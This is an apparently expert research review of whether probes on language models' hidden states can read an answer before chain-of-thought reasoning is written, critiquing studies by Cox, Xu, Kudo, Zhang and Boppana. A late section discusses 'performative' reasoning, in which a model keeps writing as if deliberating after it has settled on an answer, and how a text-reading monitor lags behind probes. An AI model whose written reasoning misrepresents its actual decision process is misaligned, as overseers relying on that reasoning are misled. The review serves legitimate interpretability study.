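Researchers can estimate the ceiling by having the model answer each question many times. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines stability as the share of completions from a given point in the reasoning that reach the same final answer as the original run. Stability measured before the first word of reasoning shows how far the prompt determines the answer. The paper reports that correct answers are not always more stable than wrong ones. Researchers can also score the probe against a rate instead of a single run, as *What Am I Missing?* (2026)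 does for a probe that predicts how often a model will be right.

Cox and colleagues don't report a ceiling, but their AUCs give some indication of it. On two of their tasks, the probes reached at least 0.988 for every model, which would be impossible if the answers varied much from run to run. On Logical Deduction, the highest AUC was 0.878, and we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to sampling.

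### Choosing the layer and position

Trying every layer and reporting the best test score will overstate the probe's accuracy, as the chance calculation for 64 layers showed. Boppana and colleagues report results for the best-performing layer, and Cox and colleagues use the layer with the highest AUC on their test questions. Han and colleagues fixed two layers in advance for one experiment. For another, they split the questions into five parts and made every choice about a probe without using the part they tested it on.

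Choosing the best position would distort the result even more. In *Why2Speak*, where a model decides whether to intervene, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.631 of a classifier that reads only the text. At the end of the reasoning it was 0.976, so the best score over all positions would not show what the probe could predict in advance. Cox and colleagues avoided this by always applying the probe at the colon before the reasoning.

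Test questions also have to differ in substance from the training questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection* reports that an earlier paper on the same model built several examples from each source item and split them at random, so near-copies of the test examples ended up in the training data. Relying on a single training run can also mislead. In two of three runs of one comparison by Han and colleagues, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The third run showed the reverse because one probe had failed to train properly.

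### Logical Deduction and Sports

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks has two possible answers:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence about a historical event contain something from the wrong period?
- Logical Deduction: is a statement about the order of some objects plausible, given a few facts?
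- Social Chemistry: is an action socially acceptable?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible?

The prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, and trained the probes on the answer's meaning, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

The AUC was at least 0.988 on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on Sports and from 0.688 to 0.878 on Logical Deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to Logical Deduction questions while reasoning. For GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the AUC exceeded 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower than for the other models on the remaining tasks.

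None of these AUCs is a probe-direct gap. To estimate one, we can convert each AUC with the formula above and then switch the target from the model's answer to the correct one. Let *m* be the probability that the probe matches the model's answer and *c* the model's accuracy after reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, the probe is right if it matches a correct answer or contradicts a wrong one. If it matches right and wrong answers equally often, its accuracy is

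*mc* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*).

For Gemma 2 9B on Logical Deduction, *m* is 0.795 and *c* is 0.896, so the probe's accuracy is 0.712 + 0.021 = 73.4%, which is 8 points above direct answering. The next table applies the same calculation to every model on the two tasks with the lower AUCs. The last three columns are estimates. Cox and colleagues do not report these estimates, which assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, balanced classes and independent errors.

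| Task and model | Direct | After reasoning | AUC | Probe matches model | Probe is correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 | 63.6% | 53.3% | −9.1 |
| Logic, Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 79.5% | 73.4% | +8.0 |
| Logic, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 | 65.0% | 55.3% | −8.9 |
| Logic, Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 | 63.7% | 59.1% | −13.3 |
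| Logic, Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 | 70.6% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| Sports, Gemma 2 2B | 67.2% | 76.4% | 0.924 | 84.4% | 68.2% | +1.0 |
| Sports, Gemma 2 9B | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 88.6% | 80.1% | +2.3 |
| Sports, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.4% | 74.2% | 0.808 | 73.1% | 61.2% | −5.2 |
| Sports, Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.8% | 81.0% | 0.903 | 82.1% | 69.9% | +0.1 |
| Sports, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 | 89.4% | 79.1% | −0.5 |

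Of the ten cases, only Gemma 2 9B on Logical Deduction has a clearly positive gap. Each direct-answer accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the gaps on Sports are indistinguishable from zero. If choosing the best layer on the test questions had inflated Gemma 2 9B's AUCs by 0.02, its gap would fall to about 6 points on Logical Deduction and to almost zero on Sports.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. An own-answer probe might reproduce all of the model's mistakes, since these are among its training labels. If it did, its accuracy for Gemma 2 9B would be 69% on Logical Deduction and 78% on Sports, and the gaps would be about 4 points and zero. If the probe were instead right mostly where the model is wrong, the gaps would be larger than the table shows.

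On the other two tasks, the AUCs are so close to 1 that the probes must match the models' answers almost every time. But a perfect own-answer probe is only as accurate as the model's final answer, so its gap equals the improvement from reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B on Social Chemistry, the AUC was 0.996, but accuracy was 89.8% without reasoning and 88.6% with it, so even a perfect probe would have a gap of −1.2 points. The probes predict the final answer best on the tasks where a positive gap is hardest to get.

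We could instead score both the probe and the direct answer against the model's answer after reasoning. Cox and colleagues don't report how often Gemma 2 9B's direct answers match its reasoned ones. If the errors are independent, the same formula gives a match rate of 62% on Logical Deduction and 72% on Sports, and the probe leads by 17 points on both. But the same questions are probably hard with and without reasoning, which would make the answers match more often. Given the accuracies, they could match at most 75.8% and 88.8% of the time, in which case the probe would lead by 4 points on Logical Deduction and not at all on Sports.

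### Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis

The baseline so far has been Gemma's accuracy when prompted to give only the answer. Cox and colleagues also made the models answer early by replacing their reasoning with "..." and having them complete the sentence that states the best answer. They did this for 50 questions per model and task, all of which the model had answered correctly after reasoning. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed.

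For Gemma 2 9B, 80% of the answers on Logical Deduction survived, but only 48% on Sports. Used as the baseline, these figures change the comparison completely:

| Comparison for Gemma 2 9B | Logical Deduction | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe against own answer, direct answer against correct answer | +14 | +11 |
| Both against the correct answer | +8 | +2 |
| Both against the answer after reasoning | +17 | +17 |
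| Probe against own answer, minus share surviving the ellipsis | 0 | +41 |

All four rows use the same probe and the same AUCs, and the second and third also assume that errors are independent. With the ellipsis as the baseline, the gap disappears on Logical Deduction and becomes very large on Sports. The two tasks clearly differ, even though 50 questions give wide 95% intervals, roughly 67% to 89% for the first survival rate and 35% to 61% for the second.

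The last row isn't a fair comparison either. The probe's figure covers all 500 test questions, while the ellipsis test covers only questions that the model had answered correctly. The prompts also differed. For ordinary direct answers, the four worked examples contained no reasoning and the instructions asked for the answer alone. In the ellipsis test, the examples still contained reasoning and the instructions still told the model to explain its thinking. Cox and colleagues think the examples with reasoning probably made the ellipsis test easier, and they don't compare its results directly with the accuracy of ordinary direct answers.

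On Sports, though, the ellipsis version seems to have been much harder for Gemma 2 9B. The test used only correct answers, so every change is a new mistake. With two options, a survival rate of 48% is about what guessing would give, yet the model got 77.8% of all Sports questions right when asked for the answer alone. Perhaps it gave the same answer to nearly every question once it saw the ellipsis. The low survival rate therefore can't show that Gemma had no answer before reasoning, and a probe that beats this baseline by 41 points may have found only what a better prompt would elicit.

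High survival rates can mislead in the opposite direction. On Logical Deduction, 98% to 100% of the answers survived for the three smallest models, although their direct-answer accuracy was only 62% to 72%. These models may have worked out the answer before the reasoning, or they may have a strong tendency to say "yes" with or without it. In the second case, their correct answers would mostly be "yes" and would survive the ellipsis without any computation. Including questions that the models got wrong and balancing the 50 questions between "yes" and "no" would each help to separate the two explanations.

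### Questions where the two answers differ

Overall scores mix questions on which the model's direct and reasoned answers agree with questions on which they differ. When they agree, a probe that predicts one also predicts the other, so only the questions on which they differ can show which one the probe predicts. The most informative comparison is therefore to run every question both ways, keep those with different answers, and check which answer the probe outputs.

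If Gemma 2 9B's direct and reasoned errors on Logical Deduction are independent, its 500 test questions divide as follows:

| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Expected number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 293 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 155 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 |

The direct and reasoned answers agree on 311 of the 500 questions, or 62%. A probe that only copied the direct answer would match the reasoned answer on those questions and miss the other 189, so it would score 62%. At the estimated 79.5%, the probe matches the reasoned answer on about 398 questions. Even if it matches on all 311 questions where the two answers agree, it must also match on at least 87 of the other 189.

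That would be evidence that the probe picks up more than the direct answer. But the minimum of 87 depends on the estimated agreement. If Gemma's direct and reasoned answers agree on 75.8% of questions, the maximum, they differ on 121, and the probe has to match the reasoned answer on only about 19 of those. If the researchers report the split, nobody needs to estimate this number.

The 189 questions also aren't equally informative. On 155 of them, the reasoned answer is correct, so a probe could match it by finishing the computation itself. Matches are harder to explain this way on the other 34, where reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer that it doesn't give directly. A probe that predicts "yes" on these questions when the model will wrongly conclude "yes" must be using information related to how the model will reason. That information could still be a property of the question, such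 as a phrase that often causes reasoning errors, so a text-only classifier should be tested on the same questions. With 34 questions, the share of matches would also have a standard error of up to 9 points, so a reliable answer would need several hundred such questions.

Sampling affects this comparison as well. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time both with and without reasoning, two runs will differ 48% of the time even though the reasoning has made no difference. It would be better to sample several direct answers and several reasoned ones for each question, and to keep only the questions where each method has a clear most common answer and those two answers differ.

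No published study seems to have reported this split for an early probe, though there should be enough questions for one. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions, mostly about everyday knowledge and logic. The answer changed in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and 65% for smaller models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. That study did not include probes, but Cox and colleagues had direct answers, reasoned answers and probe scores for the same tasks, so the split may need little more than a new analysis of their data.

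The closest published result comes from Han and colleagues, who looked at the 102 test questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong after reasoning. Their probe output the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time, so it was evidently predicting the model's answer rather than solving the questions. But the probe read hidden states from throughout the reasoning, not just from before it, and Han and colleagues don't compare its output with the model's direct answers. Qwen3-8B might have given most of the same wrong answers without reasoning, and the probe would then have scored just as well by picking up the direct answer.

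## Comparing early probes with full reasoning

A probe can also score below the model's direct answers. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, the first version of *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this on almost all of their twelve tasks. They concluded that models mostly work from one step to the next, without a precise plan for where the reasoning will end. But a weak probe can also produce a low score, so the conclusion depends on how they built the probe and what they compared it with.

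### How Tele-Lens works

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens. It takes the hidden state H at one position and one layer, transforms it with a small trained network, and feeds the result into the model's own output layer:

H′ = GeLU(H A) B

P = softmax(H′ L)

For Qwen3-32B, the matrix A reduces the hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 256, and B expands it back to 5,120. The probe applies GeLU between these two steps. This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, which makes the probe nonlinear. L is the model's output layer, and softmax turns its scores into a probability for every token. The researchers train only A and B, about 2.6 million weights per layer, and keep L fixed.

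They used this design for three targets:

- The final answer, which is always one of 20 tokens, such as "odd", "YES", a digit or the letter of an option.
- The next eight tokens of the reasoning. An extra trained vector, added to H, sets how far ahead the probe predicts.
- The total length of the reasoning. Here a regression layer replaces the output layer and gives a number.

Besides Parity, Cycle, Subsum, GSM8K, AIME and CommonsenseQA, there were six other tasks:

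| Task | What the model has to do | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, after reasoning | 7B model, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems for schools | 39.3% | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Zebra | Work out from clues who lives in which house | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from a long story | 55.8% | 65.5% | 53.8% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from 57 subjects | 78.8% | 91.4% | 78.5% |
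| QuALITY | Answer questions about extracts from a text | 92.6% | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| GPQA | Answer expert-level science questions | 42.6% | 63.8% | 36.4% |

Xu and colleagues made the 7B model in the last column by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, with reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the twelve tasks. The reward depended on the format of the response and on whether the final answer was correct. After training, the model scored 98.3% on Parity and 97.2% on Cycle. Its reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with more than 10,600 for Qwen3-32B.

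Xu and colleagues treat this model as an "upper bound" on planning because it knows the tasks and reasons more steadily. Its training makes that bound doubtful, since an answer found while writing earned the same reward as one found beforehand. Training therefore did not favor working anything out early, and it may even have taught the model to rely more on its written steps.

### Counting to the last digit

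On Parity, Xu and colleagues applied the final-answer probe after each of the last few digits that the model counted. These are the average probabilities that the probe gave to the answer the model ended up with:

| Point in the reasoning | 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth-last digit | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
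| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

So the probe can't decode the answer until the count is complete. In the Cycle examples the paper plots, the probability likewise stays flat until the model has followed a complete path or loop.

The Parity series is weaker evidence about the model's progress than it seems, because partial progress on this task doesn't show in the final answer. In the two strings that the paper prints in full, the digit to be counted makes up about half of the string (18 of 41 digits in one, 9 of 14 in the other). If the other strings are similar, the last digit is about as likely to change the parity as to leave it alone, so someone who had counted every digit but the last would still have to guess. A hidden state with a perfect running count would therefore give the same 0.51 as a hidden state with no count.

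The series suggests that the two models don't look ahead. The last digit is in the prompt, so a model that had counted up to the second-last digit could add the last one at once. Either the models don't do this until they reach the last digit in their own text, or they do it in a form that Tele-Lens doesn't detect. We would need a probe for the running count to find out how far the models had counted at each point.

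### An early signal on easier questions

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rises within the first few tokens, when the model has written little more than "Okay, let's see". Xu and colleagues call this a "gist" of the answer and find it mainly on knowledge and reading comprehension tasks.

They also tested whether this signal is useful. They let the model write five tokens of reasoning and measured how spread out the probe's probabilities were over the 20 possible answers:

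uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀) / log 20.

This value is 0 if the probe is certain and 1 if it gives all 20 answers the same probability. If the value fell below 0.1 at any of the first positions, they stopped the reasoning, switched thinking mode off and took the model's direct answer.

Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU, 3.2% of QuALITY and 1.2% of GPQA. It never did so on Parity, Cycle, Subsum or any of the maths tasks. Across all twelve tasks, it skipped an average of 2.8% of the reasoning and lost an average of 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. The 7B model skipped 13.3% and lost 0.47 points.

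The probe seems to achieve this partly by identifying, within each task, the questions the model can answer directly. Recognising which task a question comes from would also help, since direct answers on CommonsenseQA are nearly as good as reasoned ones. With 500 test questions per task, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning about 166 times, and the loss of 0.03 points corresponds to only two additional wrong answers. Given the usual difference between direct and reasoned answers, skipping the same number of questions in each task at random would have led to about 14 more wrong answers.

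That is consistent with the model already having an answer to those questions. But the procedure used only the probe's confidence, not the answer it predicted, so the result is equally consistent with a probe that detects easy questions.

### Predicting the text and its length

When the probe predicted upcoming tokens, Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's five most probable ones. For the 7B model, predictions of the next two tokens were correct more than half the time, and accuracy declined for tokens further ahead. It fell quickly on MMLU and GPQA but declined less on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern ("count = 8", then the next digit).

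This is weak evidence against a plan, because the experiment tests whether the model has its next line of text ready, and a plan would normally be more abstract than that. A model could have settled on going through the digits from left to right, or on ruling out options one at a time, without having settled the wording of any sentence. Eight tokens are also a very small part of reasoning that often runs to thousands.

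The probe mostly couldn't predict the length of the reasoning from its first tokens. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where predicted and actual length were highly correlated, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. On both tasks, longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, so the probe only has to detect the length of the input. Predictions were poor on Cycle, where the reasoning is as long as the path between the two points, which can't be determined without following the path.

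This seems to contradict Sheng and colleagues, who predicted the length of reasoning on competition maths quite well. But they studied different models and fitted their regression to one kind of problem at one position, whereas Xu and colleagues trained a single probe at each layer for all tasks and positions. A rough estimate of difficulty would be enough for a high correlation among maths problems, but it might not help at all to predict path length in Cycle.

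### What a score below direct answering shows

For each task, Xu and colleagues compared guessing, the early probe, direct answering and full reasoning. They scored the early probe by its best accuracy among the first positions of the reasoning, which favours the probe. They plot the probe's accuracies without listing them, but they report in the text that the early probe scored below both direct answering and full reasoning on almost all tasks. In their slides for the ICML conference, they describe this as an early gist that is weaker than answering directly.

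"Direct answering" means something different for each of the two models. Qwen3-32B answered with its thinking mode off. For the 7B model, the researchers fine-tuned a separate model to answer without reasoning. Like the probe, this separate model learned from labels, but fine-tuning can also teach a model new computations, so the fine-tuned model outscoring the probe would be little evidence about the hidden states the probe read.

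Xu and colleagues infer from the comparison that the early signals "do not arise from precise plans in latent space". This doesn't follow from a low score alone. Probe accuracy and direct-answer accuracy are both lower bounds, the first on what can be read from the model's hidden states and the second on what the model can work out in one pass, so the higher of the two is more informative. On QuALITY, Qwen3-32B gets 92.6% of the questions right when it answers directly, so a single pass over the prompt is enough for most of them. A probe that scores lower has either missed something the model can produce or read a state in which the model hadn't yet produced it.

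A linear probe on the last hidden state of the direct prompt can always do as well as direct answering, because the model computes its direct answer by applying the output layer to that state, and the probe could learn the same weights. When a probe scores lower, the cause must be its training, which hidden state it reads, or the difference between the probe's prompt and the direct prompt, and all three apply to Tele-Lens.

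The most serious problem is probably the training. At each layer, a single probe was trained on all twelve tasks and every stage of the reasoning. To save storage, Xu and colleagues kept only 5% of the reasoning tokens from Qwen3-32B's training problems. Each task had up to 4,000 problems, so if they sampled tokens evenly, the probe saw at most about 200 examples per task for any one early position. Nearly all of the 2.4 million hidden states in the training set came from later in the reasoning. A probe trained this way will be good at recognising an answer that the model has just worked out in writing. It may be much worse at recognising an answer that the model has before it starts reasoning, especially if the model represents the two differently.

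The probe also reads only one position at a time, which can make it miss an answer that a probe reading many positions would find. Boppana and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe with an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each position, averages the hidden states accordingly and classifies the result. Both predicted which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose on MMLU. Averaged over all positions in the text, the linear probe was 31.9% accurate and the attention probe 88.0%.

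The size of that difference should be treated with some caution, because Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings for the attention probe and then reused them for the linear one. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, even the attention probe fell to 25.5%, about the accuracy of guessing. Tele-Lens, unlike the linear probe, found the answer from single positions near the end of the Parity reasoning. So reading one position isn't always a handicap, but a failure at the first few tokens doesn't rule out that the answer was available at some position in the prompt.

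Tele-Lens could also fail because the answer takes a form it can't decode. The high values at the end of the Parity runs offer some reassurance that the probe can turn a completed count into "odd" or "even". They don't show that it could read a parity that the model had computed in some other way before writing anything. As a positive control, researchers could state the answer in the prompt, ask the model to reason anyway, and check that the probe detects the answer at the first token. They could also apply the same probe to the end of the direct prompt, where it should match the model's direct accuracy.

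The difference between the prompts also matters, because a model that is about to reason may not work out the answer until later. Qwen3-32B doesn't need the answer to write "Okay, let's see". In that case the low probe score is accurate, but it shows only that the model hadn't worked out the answer yet.

The probe learned to predict the model's own answers, but the comparison uses task accuracy. If the probe's figures measure agreement with the model's answers, they can differ from the probe's accuracy by at most the model's error rate after reasoning. That error rate is under 3% on MATH, GSM8K and QuALITY, so the difference can't explain a large deficit there. On GPQA and MuSR, the difference could be as much as 36 and 35 points, respectively.

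The case for "no early answer" is therefore strongest on Parity and Cycle because both the probe and direct answering scored close to chance there, not because the probe scored lower. The two methods have different weaknesses, and neither detected an answer. On knowledge questions, where direct answers are often correct, a lower probe score mainly shows that the probe is missing something.

### The gap between the probe and the reasoned answer

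Full reasoning beat the early probe by even more, and Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence against a plan. On Parity, the probe and direct answering both scored near 50%, while Qwen3-32B got 80.9% after reasoning. The reasoning clearly helped the model do something it couldn't do when answering directly. The gain could come from the written tally, the extra computation, or both.

The model may still have had a plan before it started reasoning. The gap of 31 points would be the same whether it already had a procedure for counting the digits, which a probe for the final answer would miss, or improvised each step.

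This comparison also depends on whether the target is the model's own final answer or the correct answer. If it is the model's own answer, full reasoning scores 100% by definition, so a probe that matches that answer 70% of the time is 30 points behind even if reasoning never improved an answer. The gap measures the value of reasoning only if both scores are measured against the correct answer.

Xu and colleagues made more cautious claims in the later version. They changed the title from a statement that there is no global plan to a question about how far ahead models plan. In the preprint, they concluded that models "do not plan the end" before the reasoning starts. In the slides, they wrote that the answer is "not reliably encoded far in advance", that hidden states "generally" have limited foresight, and that models don't grasp the length of their reasoning "precisely".

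These narrower claims fit the evidence better, since the experiments could detect only plans that Tele-Lens can read. The slides state the assumption that if there were a precise plan early on, its strength should "in principle" be measurable with the three targets. That is reasonable for the final answer, but much less certain for a route, which might have no fixed wording or length.

### When intermediate results appear

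Some of the objections to Tele-Lens don't apply to Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They used small arithmetic problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

and trained a separate linear probe for each type of problem, each variable, each layer and each token position. Every probe had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. No equation occurred in both sets, so a probe couldn't simply memorise that 2 + 3 makes 5. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out the steps, and the models solved nearly all the problems. The correct answer and the model's own answer were therefore almost always the same.

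The table shows the highest probe accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, first across all positions in the question and then across all positions in the reasoning.

| Problem | Value | In the question | In the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | A | 49.2% | 100% |
| | B | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 22.6% | 100% |
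| | A | 18.1% | 100% |

Kudo and colleagues count a value as available once a probe reads it with more than 90% accuracy. For every value in the table, accuracy first passed 90% in the equation where the model wrote the value down, and it started to rise a few tokens earlier. So in the longest problem, the model arrived at C, then B, then A, each close to where it appears in the text. The researchers conclude that models compute the answer while they write, and haven't yet derived it when they finish reading the question.

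This is convincing for answers that take two or three additions. The probes for these answers scored around 20% before the reasoning, which is probably no better than guessing. All the answers are single digits, but they may not be equally common. When Kudo and colleagues repeated the test with nine models on a two-step problem, the probes for the final answer scored exactly 17.8% on five of them. Most likely, 17.8% of the test problems had the same answer and these probes predicted it every time.

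The 90% threshold obscures the probe's partial success on single additions. Before the model had written anything, a probe could read the result of an addition such as 2 + 3 about half the time, and 67.4% of the time with Qwen2.5-32B. So the models do some of the arithmetic while they read, or at least get close enough for a linear probe to finish it. The evidence is better described as a steep decline in early computation with each additional step than as a complete absence of it.

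Some problems contained an equation that the model didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5 in a question about A and B. The probe for C reached only 43.7% before the reasoning and 23.7% during it. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model efficiently leaves out what it doesn't need. But before the reasoning, the probe for B, which the model did need, did only slightly better, at 47.7%. The model seems to have treated the equations for B and C alike while reading. The difference arose later, when it wrote out the steps for B and never mentioned C.

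These results support Xu and colleagues where their evidence was weakest, because each probe here was trained for only one position. The results still depend on linear probes, however. The format also gave the model space to work out each value in turn, so starting early would have helped little.

### Judging an answer before it is written

Models that reason at length often reach an answer and then try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied these intermediate answers in six open reasoning models. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained one answer, and had another language model mark that answer right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

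The AUC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems but less well from maths to logic puzzles, where a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.56.

To find out how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, reading its hidden states partway through a piece, before it had written its next answer.

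| Share of the piece already written | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| Peak | 79% |

The probe's accuracy rose quickly at first, then barely changed until it rose again in the last tenth of the piece. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "look-ahead" information. The late rise is consistent with the model forming its answer just before writing it, as in the arithmetic problems. The early rise may only reflect the difficulty of the problem. Most intermediate answers in many of their datasets were also correct, so a probe might reach 65% accuracy by nearly always predicting "right".

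Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning once it gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct. This cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The answer was already in the text by then, so the saving shows that models keep checking answers that are good enough. It doesn't show whether they had an answer before they began reasoning.

### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

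Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would finally choose, at each step of the models' reasoning: their attention probe, a forced answer, and the judgement of a *monitor*, a second language model that read the reasoning so far. The monitor had to name the option that the reasoning was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

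On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared the rates of improvement by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaging the difference between the slopes. A value near 0 means the two methods improved at about the same rate. If the slopes are measured over the full length of the reasoning, a value of 0.4 means the monitor gained roughly 40 percentage points more than the other method.

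| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning with a high value is called "performative", meaning that the model continues as if it were still working out the answer when it is already confident in one. The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS.

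On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers show the same pattern as the probe, with low scores early in the reasoning. The probe's low scores alone could have been a failure to transfer, because it learned only from MMLU questions, but forced answering needs no training. The agreement makes it much more likely that R1 usually hasn't settled on an answer to these questions when it begins. R1 does start with some information about the answers, though. At the beginning of the reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on 40% of the questions, compared with the 56% expected from two independent guesses among four options.

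The measurements don't justify the word "performative". The monitor had instructions to reply "N/A" while the model was still considering the options, so its early score was bound to be low. A gap between the probe and the monitor will appear whenever a model leans towards an answer before stating it, even if the model then checks that answer honestly. The mix of questions also matters, because MMLU largely tests recall.

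Boppana and colleagues also found signs that the later reasoning is at least partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave R1's answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. About one step in 50 in these responses contained a change of course, such as a correction or a sudden realisation, compared with about one in 22 in the others. If these changes were only for effect, we wouldn't expect them to be rarer when the probe's confidence was high throughout.

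Whether the probe or the forced answer is more accurate can also vary between models. At the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed, which resembles what Xu and colleagues found with Qwen3-32B. For GPT-OSS on the same questions, the probe was right more often. In two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model cut off late in its reasoning may give whatever answer the latest steps make plausible. If so, the probe's large lead at that stage arises because the interruption disturbed the model, when most of the reasoning had already been written.

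The probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over all positions, also rose with model size, from 55.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% for one with 32 billion and 88.0% for the full R1, which has 671 billion. Larger models remember more facts, so they can answer more of the questions without working anything out. A result for one model may therefore not hold for a larger model on the same benchmark.

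Even a confident probe can be wrong about the model's final answer. One MMLU question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1's reasoning first favored the option that would be right in Python 2, and after it had gone through all the options, the probe gave that answer a probability of 90%. At step 38, the reasoning identified the difference between the two versions and switched to another answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

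## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

On the Python question, the probe's prediction changed along with R1's reasoning, so the probe was tracking the answer. But a probe can track an answer using information that the model doesn't use to produce it.

### Why a model may not use readable information

Suppose one number in Qwen3-32B's hidden state is 1 when a string has an odd number of 7s and 0 otherwise, but every later layer gives this number a weight of zero. A probe could read the parity perfectly, yet changing the 1 to a 0 would not affect what the model writes.

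Unused information can easily get into a hidden state. *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui's study of rhyming couplets, gives an example. If the hidden state at a line break draws heavily on the last word of the line, it will contain information about the rhyme, even if no later computation reads it from that position. The hidden state at the colon after "Let's think step by step" draws on the whole question, so it can pick up signs of the answer in the same way.

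To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can intervene in three main ways:

| Intervention | What researchers do | What a changed answer shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a direction to the hidden state | The direction can influence the answer | The push may be much larger than any natural difference |
| Patching | Replace the state with one from another run | Something that differs between the two states can influence the answer | The new state brings more than the answer with it |
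| Erasure | Remove the information from the state | The model needed something that the erasure removed | The erasure may also damage other information |

Steering and patching test whether the information is sufficient to change the answer, while erasure tests whether it is necessary. To erase a direction w, researchers can replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·u − m)u,

where u is w scaled to length 1 and m is halfway between the average values of h·u for "yes" and "no" questions. Every question then has the same value along u. The answer may still be readable along other directions or at other positions, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the information was unnecessary. Training a new probe after the erasure would show whether anything readable is left.

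### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues used their probe's direction w to steer the model. As the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, they changed the hidden state at every new token, in the layer where the probe had the highest AUC:

h′ = h + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiment used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and pushed it towards the wrong answer at strengths from 2 to 20, in steps of 2.

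A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model that answers at random will change half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. Cox and colleagues therefore also steered along random directions of the same length as w and at right angles to it, drawing a new one for each of 50 questions. The flip rate for these directions generally levelled off at around 50%. The probe's direction flipped more answers for every model and task, usually by a substantial margin. The margin was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because the random directions had less effect on these larger models.

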